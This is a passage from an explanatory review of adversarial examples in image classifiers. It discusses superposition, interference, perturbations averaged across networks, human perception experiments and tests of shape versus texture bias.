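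The table gives the share of successful perturbations that scored below 0.10 on CIFAR-10. The last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours weights that still work well when changed slightly.

| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

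Bugs are common among the weakest perturbations and almost absent among the stronger ones. The averaging experiment used a limit of 0.02, or about 5/255, and at that limit most of the CIFAR-10 perturbations changed shared features. Bugs might be more common with CW and DeepFool, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, but Crawford and colleagues' figures are for an attack similar to BIM.

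Following an earlier experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, they also made perturbations designed not to fool the other four networks. Networks trained on these scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with tied labels, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary perturbations. The 62.0% is close to Ilyas and colleagues' result, while the 33.4% is about ten points lower than theirs. A new network evidently learns about the classes from the same part of a perturbation that fools other networks.

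Bugs are also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images kept their new class, compared with 3.9% of those designed not to transfer. Of the images designed not to transfer, 85.7% returned to their original class.

Averaging over networks probably removes bugs, since each bug belongs to one network, and this probably accounts for some of the noise that disappears. SAM could help test this, because Crawford and colleagues found that it reduces bugs without making the shared features harder to change. If bugs hide the object, people should recognise it more easily in perturbations from a single SAM-trained network than in those from a single ordinary one.

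However, the four comparison networks had the same design as the attacked network, so some of what Crawford and colleagues count as features of the data could be quirks of that design.

### Superposition

Retraining shows that perturbations contain useful information, but not how the network stores it. Research on how networks work internally suggests that a perturbation could consist of features people understand and still look like noise.

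A network often needs to represent more features than a layer has neurons. It can do this through superposition, in which each feature has its own direction in the space of neuron values, but the directions are not all at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly changes the values the network computes for others, which researchers call interference. This interference is usually small because most features are absent from most images.

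Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features:

- cat: (1, 0)
- dog: (0, 1)
- fence: (−0.6, 0.8)

The network adds up the directions of the features in the image, each multiplied by its amount. The first neuron's value is the score for "cat" and the second's is the score for "dog", and the network outputs the label with the higher score. An image with 0.6 of cat, 0.4 of dog and no fence gives (0.6, 0.4), so the output is "cat".

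Adding 0.2 of fence changes the neurons to (0.48, 0.56), and the answer becomes "dog" even though the attacker has added nothing that looks like a dog. Adding 0.2 of dog instead would only produce a tie at (0.6, 0.6), so changing the unrelated feature is more effective.

A real layer may represent thousands of features. If 500 unrelated features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.01 raises the dog reading by 0.25. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use this effect to explain why perturbations look like noise. The attack changes many features that share only their interference with the target, and a person who might recognise any one of them alone would not recognise a faint mixture of hundreds.

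### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. These networks represent more features when features are rarely present, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features occurred. They trained 30 networks this way and attacked each one by changing its inputs by up to 10% of their typical L2 norm.

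Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except that vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in an adversarially trained one.

The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on each of several ResNet-18 networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. These autoencoders reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features at a time, and they did so more accurately for the more robust networks. The researchers take this as a sign of less superposition, since fewer overlapping features should be easier to separate. Adversarial training could also simplify the activity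 in some other way, although they say they know of no plausible candidate.

They argue that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples and could also explain the relabelling results, because perturbations combine features that are useful for classification. This explanation is less convincing for features like the fence. A second network trained on the perturbations could learn to associate fences with dogs, but that would not help it classify real photographs. The parts of the perturbations that do help must be real features of dogs or patterns that predict dogs in the original data.

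### Predicting an attack from interference

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) derives the form of the best attack. (An October 2025 version was titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.) In its simplest task, each input contains different amounts of evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most. A linear network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then scores each class.

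Because the inputs are artificial, the researchers can calculate the right answer after any perturbation. They count an attack as successful only if the network's output changes and the right answer does not. With photographs, someone would have to judge whether the object is still the same.

To move the answer from class j to class k with the smallest L2 norm, the attack should change the evidence for each class i in proportion to

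wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ),

where w is the direction for a class. In the example above, the attack from "cat" to "dog" should change cat, dog and fence in the ratio −1 : 1 : 1.4. If all directions were at right angles, the value for fence would be zero, and the attack would have to change the evidence for cats and dogs themselves.

Gradient attacks closely matched this prediction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The match alone is weak evidence for superposition, because in a linear network a gradient attack should find the best direction however the features are arranged. A more informative finding is that interference lets these attacks fool the network without changing the right answer.

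The transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the training data influence the arrangement, so networks trained on similar data tend to have similar interference. They also report the predicted pattern in attacks on vision transformers, which process an image as patches. Some of these transformers had a narrow layer added before the output to force superposition. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

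### What interference predicts for an average

Averaging perturbations across networks should cancel interference peculiar to one network and preserve interference that networks share. This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental result.

Network A is the one in the example, and network B has the fence in the opposite direction, (0.6, −0.8). An attack on A changes cat, dog and fence in the ratio −1 : 1 : 1.4, and an attack on B in the ratio −1 : 1 : −1.4. The average of the two is −1 : 1 : 0, which weakens the cat, strengthens the dog and leaves the fence unchanged. This average would be easier to recognise than either perturbation. The table compares perturbations that each have an L2 norm of 0.15, added to the image with 0.6 of cat and 0.4 of dog.

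| Perturbation | A's cat and dog readings | B's cat and dog readings |
|---|---|---|
| Made on A | 0.46 and 0.56: "dog" | 0.59 and 0.39: "cat" |
| Average of A and B | 0.49 and 0.51: "dog" | 0.49 and 0.51: "dog" |

The average also transfers better than A's own perturbation and has a smaller effect on A. Menn and colleagues also found clearer shapes, better transfer and some loss of strength against the original network.

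Menn and colleagues' averages fooled most of the test models with changes of 0.02, which should leave the object easily recognisable to people. The example, however, does not reproduce this important part of their results. With the fence gone, each network measures the true amounts of cat and dog, so the average works only because the image now contains more dog than cat. If superposition explains the test models' errors, some of the interference must be common to many networks and survive the averaging.

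That is plausible, because the ImageNet networks learned from largely the same photographs. Suppose three-quarters of the networks have the fence in A's direction and the rest in B's. The average then changes cat, dog and fence in the ratio −1 : 1 : 0.7, and the fence accounts for about a fifth of the perturbation's squared size. With many such features, the average could contain a visible cat or dog and still get much of its effect from a mixture that people cannot interpret.

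Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task would be a good place to test this, because the researchers know every feature and the right answer for every altered input. They could average perturbations over many networks and measure how much of the result falls on unrelated features. They could also measure how often it fools a new network without changing the right answer. Repeating this with more and less similar networks would show whether the averages that look cleanest also fool new networks, or whether fooling them depends on the interference that remains.

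## Tests on people, and tests of shape against texture

A perturbation that changes features people also use might influence people as well as networks. Menn and colleagues' participants saw the averaged perturbations alone and greatly magnified, so their score of 80.7% shows that people can interpret such pictures. The study did not test whether the same perturbations would affect people at their real strength, inside a photograph. Other researchers have studied that question using other perturbations.

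### Guessing a network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which labels networks had given to strange pictures. Many were "fooling images", patterns that a search program built from scratch until a network confidently classified them as an object. The pattern fills the whole picture at full strength, so these tests also measure whether people can interpret a pattern they can clearly see.

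In the first experiment, 200 participants saw 48 fooling images and, for each one, chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from another image. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When participants chose among all 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify images.

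Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that the 88% is a share of participants, not of answers. Guessing at random among 48 labels on 48 images produces one match on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the network, as did half of those with one. By this rule, about 45% of participants would count as agreeing if they all guessed at random. The average participant matched the network on 10.1% of the images, well above the 2.1% expected by chance but still low. None of the 335 participants in the two versions of this task matched it on half the images.

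The choice of labels also made a large difference. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the fooling images and offered four labels for each. When the wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the picture, the rate fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For a bright orange curve that the network called a volcano, for example, these alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. When the wrong labels were random, people had probably used colour and rough shape to rule them out.

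Dujmović and colleagues repeated the test with 20 images on which ten networks largely agreed. People again did well with random labels but scored below chance with competing ones. A pattern can therefore fool many networks even when people cannot tell which label the networks gave it. In the averaging experiment, offering labels for objects with similar outlines, such as dolphin and submarine alongside great white shark, would show how much detail people can make out in the averages.

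Zhou and Firestone also showed people handwritten digits altered by an attack and asked which other digit the network had classified each one as. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that people matched the network's answer on 16% of these, compared with 11% for guessing. The MNIST perturbations that Menn and colleagues show on their own are much easier to read. The attacks were different, so the comparison is loose, but a digit that is clear by itself may be hard to see on top of another digit.

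### A glimpse of an altered photograph

Elsayed and colleagues tested perturbations added to photographs in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They designed each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet networks at once. They placed a simulated retina in front of each network. This layer keeps the centre of the image sharp and blurs the rest increasingly towards the edges, as the eye does. The blurring made the attack less likely to rely on details that people could not see.

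The attacks pushed photographs towards the other class in a pair: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbages. They changed pixel values by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, about six times the limit in the averaging experiment. Each of the 38 participants saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and then chose one of the two classes. People make mistakes at this speed even with unaltered photographs, so a small additional effect is easier to detect.

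Any strong perturbation might make a photograph harder to recognise, so the researchers also added the same perturbations upside down. These had the same strength and texture but no longer lined up with the photograph. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reanalysed the results and found that people made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The effect was far larger for two networks that had not been used to build the perturbations. Their accuracy was 85% to 95% with the upside-down perturbations and 6% to 17% with the upright ones.

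Even with this control, the attack may place strong changes over the parts of the animal that people need to see, while the upside-down version puts them elsewhere. In a later version of the cat and dog test without a time limit, 50 participants made errors on 13.5% of the altered photographs and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that covering important details could explain some of the original effect.

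Elsayed and colleagues also showed people photographs that belonged to neither of two classes and asked them to choose between the two. For example, people saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and were asked whether it was a cat or a dog. They chose the attack's target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. Covering up parts of the image can't easily explain this, because it would not make an aeroplane look more like a dog than a cat. The perturbations must have added something that suggested the target.

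The number of networks used may also affect what people see. In one example, a cat looked markedly less like a dog when Elsayed and colleagues used fewer than ten networks to perturb the image. This fits Menn and colleagues' finding that many networks produce clearer shapes, but Elsayed's group chose this cat because it already resembled a dog.

### Choosing between two altered photographs

Veerabadran and colleagues, who included several members of the earlier team, tested whether much weaker perturbations affect people who can look for as long as they like. They showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph and asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions had the same real content, so it could not determine the answer.

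The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The researchers built them using six networks together. Because participants used their own screens, the perturbations also had to work after random rotations, shifts and resizing. Each experiment had between 389 and 396 participants. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for how often people chose the version that the networks favoured, across all four limits on pixel change. Guessing would give 50%.

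| Photograph | The two versions | Networks' choice |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | More cat-like and less cat-like to the networks | 53–55% |
| Not a cat | Pushed towards "cat", and the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 55–57% |
| Neither a cat nor a truck | Pushed towards "cat" and towards "truck" | 55–57% |

The cat stands for several classes that the researchers tested, including dogs, birds and bottles.

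The first experiment is the closest to the masking effect because it includes an attack that weakens the photograph's own class. But an image could look less cat-like because the perturbation blurred it. In the second, people might have chosen whichever image was more distorted, although a control experiment suggested that they did not. The third is the most convincing because people saw the same pair of images with both questions, and their choice depended on whether the researchers asked about cats or trucks. A general preference for the sharper or more distorted image could not produce that result.

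With changes of at most 2, people in the third experiment chose the networks' answer 52% of the time, while a network not used to build the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. Each participant judged 96 pairs, excluding attention checks. If a quarter of these were at the weakest setting, a typical person would have made about 12.5 choices in the predicted direction, compared with 12 by chance. Detecting such a small effect requires many participants. Two of the researchers, Elsayed and Mozer, write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

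### What people and networks may share

These experiments make it unlikely that people are completely insensitive to what perturbations contain, and hard to maintain that everything in a perturbation is a non-robust feature with no meaning for people. But a perturbation can contain both a weak cat feature that slightly influences people and a much stronger pattern that affects only networks. The gap between 52% and 85.3% is easily consistent with both being present.

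The gap does not measure how much of the perturbation is recognisable either, because people may respond to the same feature less strongly than networks do, and some participants may not have been paying attention. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This is a weaker claim than saying both rely on visible parts such as whiskers and ears.

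One experiment suggests that edges matter. It compared perturbations from convolutional networks with those from self-attention networks, which can combine information from distant parts of an image directly. When people saw one of each and chose the more cat-like image, they picked the self-attention version about 60% to 63% of the time. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer whichever perturbation had more of them. But the correlation was only 0.16, so edge strength explains little of the variation between individual pairs.

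These perturbations also had to fool several networks at once, and most of the tests used targeted attacks, so the results may not apply to an ordinary perturbation from one network, or to Menn and colleagues' averages. Researchers could use the mirrored control to test the averages directly. They could add the averaged perturbation of a shark to one copy of the photograph and its mirror image to another, then ask people which copy looks more like a shark. If the average weakens features that people use, people should choose the mirrored version more often. The attack-strength test changed the image by about five steps, which is well within the range that Veerabadran and colleagues found to affect people.

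### The cue-conflict test

A shark outline in an averaged perturbation suggests that the networks recognise sharks by their shape, but for several years the best-known evidence suggested that networks rely more on texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. People mostly answered "aeroplane", while ImageNet networks tended to answer "elephant".

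Shape bias, the usual summary of this cue-conflict test, is the share of answers that match the shape among those that match either the shape or the texture. If a network answers "aeroplane" (the shape) 30 times, "elephant" (the texture) 60 times and something else ten times, its shape bias is 30/90, or 0.33. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) gives typical scores of 0.2 to 0.4 for networks and about 0.96 for adults.

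Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identified three problems with the way Geirhos and colleagues ran the test:

- The "texture" also contained colours and pieces of contour from the second object.
- It filled the background as well as the object, which gave a network more evidence for the texture's class.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

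Forcing a network to choose between shape and texture also doesn't show whether it needs texture. It might prefer texture when the two cues conflict, yet still classify ordinary photographs correctly without it.

### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 broad categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, such as the contour of an ear, they used a 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.

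A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after the texture filter and 83% after the 3 by 3 shuffle, but only 28% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Twenty people who saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds kept 76% of their accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

Training matters as well. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern method kept 62% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. It has the same design as the network that kept 28%, so the design doesn't make the weakness inevitable. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%. Some other networks with modern training, including versions of EfficientNet and MobileNet, still depended heavily on local shape.

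The 80% for texture probably understates its importance. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, a filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The test therefore compared a mild loss of texture with a severe loss of shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, and cutting up the local parts inevitably destroys the overall shape too. The 83% matters most for the averaged perturbations, because it shows that a network can usually give the right answer even when most of the object's overall arrangement is lost.

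Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that ordinary networks make limited use of overall shape. The researchers tested networks on scenes whose elements were arranged to form a larger, abstract shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in only 8.7% of the pictures. A ResNet-50 identified it in 36.2% after training on images that began blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually became clearer, as a child's vision does. A network trained this way on a different collection of 1.5 million images had a shape bias of 0.90, compared with 0.34 for ordinary training.

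### When an outline is enough

Networks can still respond to an outline without any texture. In *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025), Wang, Yong and colleagues adjusted plain silhouettes on a black background until a network assigned them to a chosen class. With enough detail in the outline, this worked for about 90% or more of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on each of seven networks. The silhouette for "tench" looks like a fish.

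These silhouettes also come from an attack, though, so they may not resemble anything the network uses in photographs. The one for "golden retriever" is fairly abstract and seems to work partly through small details that suggest ears and paws. It shows that an outline can be enough for a network, but not that networks normally use the whole outline.

The same researchers also looked for the smallest part of a photograph that a ResNet-50 could still classify correctly. In their examples, 4.3% of a picture of a tiger shark was enough, as was 1.7% of a picture of a candle, mainly the flame and wick. They acknowledge that the shape of the visible region might itself provide a clue. In another example, covering the teeth and dorsal fin of a great white shark made the network classify it as a hammerhead, although about 74% of the picture was still visible.

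### How local patches can add up to an outline

An average can combine small patches into a whole outline, just as it can combine a car's wheels from some networks with its roof from others. Suppose a photograph is divided into 36 squares, 12 of which contain a shark, and each network uses and perturbs only three of those 12, chosen at random. The average over many networks shows all 12 squares at about a quarter of full strength, each in the right place because all the perturbations were made for the same photograph. A person would see a shark, although each network used only a quarter of it.

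Networks that relied only on texture could produce a similar picture. If the networks recognised elephants by wrinkled skin, their perturbations would alter the skin wherever it appeared in the photograph, and the altered area would be shaped like an elephant. The shape would come from the photograph, and the viewer would recognise it.

If the networks rely on some parts more than others, those parts should stand out. This could explain why Menn and colleagues' average for a CIFAR-10 dog mainly shows the face, and why one of their sharks shows little clearly besides the head and fins. It would also fit with the importance of the teeth and dorsal fin in Wang and colleagues' example.

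A simple formula suggests a way to test how much the overall shape matters. Suppose a network's score for each class is

f(x) = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₃₆),

where xₖ is the content of square k and g measures the evidence for that class in one square. Shuffling the squares does not change any score, and the gradient for each square depends only on what is in it and not on where it is. An attack such as BIM would therefore make the same change to a piece of fin wherever the fin appeared. If researchers shuffled the photograph, computed the perturbation and then put the squares back in order, they would get exactly the perturbation for the original photograph.

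Real networks do not follow this formula exactly, but researchers could apply the same procedure to them. They could shuffle each of the 200 photographs in a 3 by 3 grid, average the perturbations from the 270 networks, rearrange the pieces and ask people to name the objects. Drawing thin grey lines between the pieces in both the shuffled and unshuffled photographs would help allow for the false edges. If people recognised the reassembled sharks as easily as those from the unshuffled photographs, the outline would not be evidence that the networks use the shark's overall shape. If the reassembled sharks were much harder to recognise, the arrangement of the parts would have to matter to the networks as well as to the viewers.
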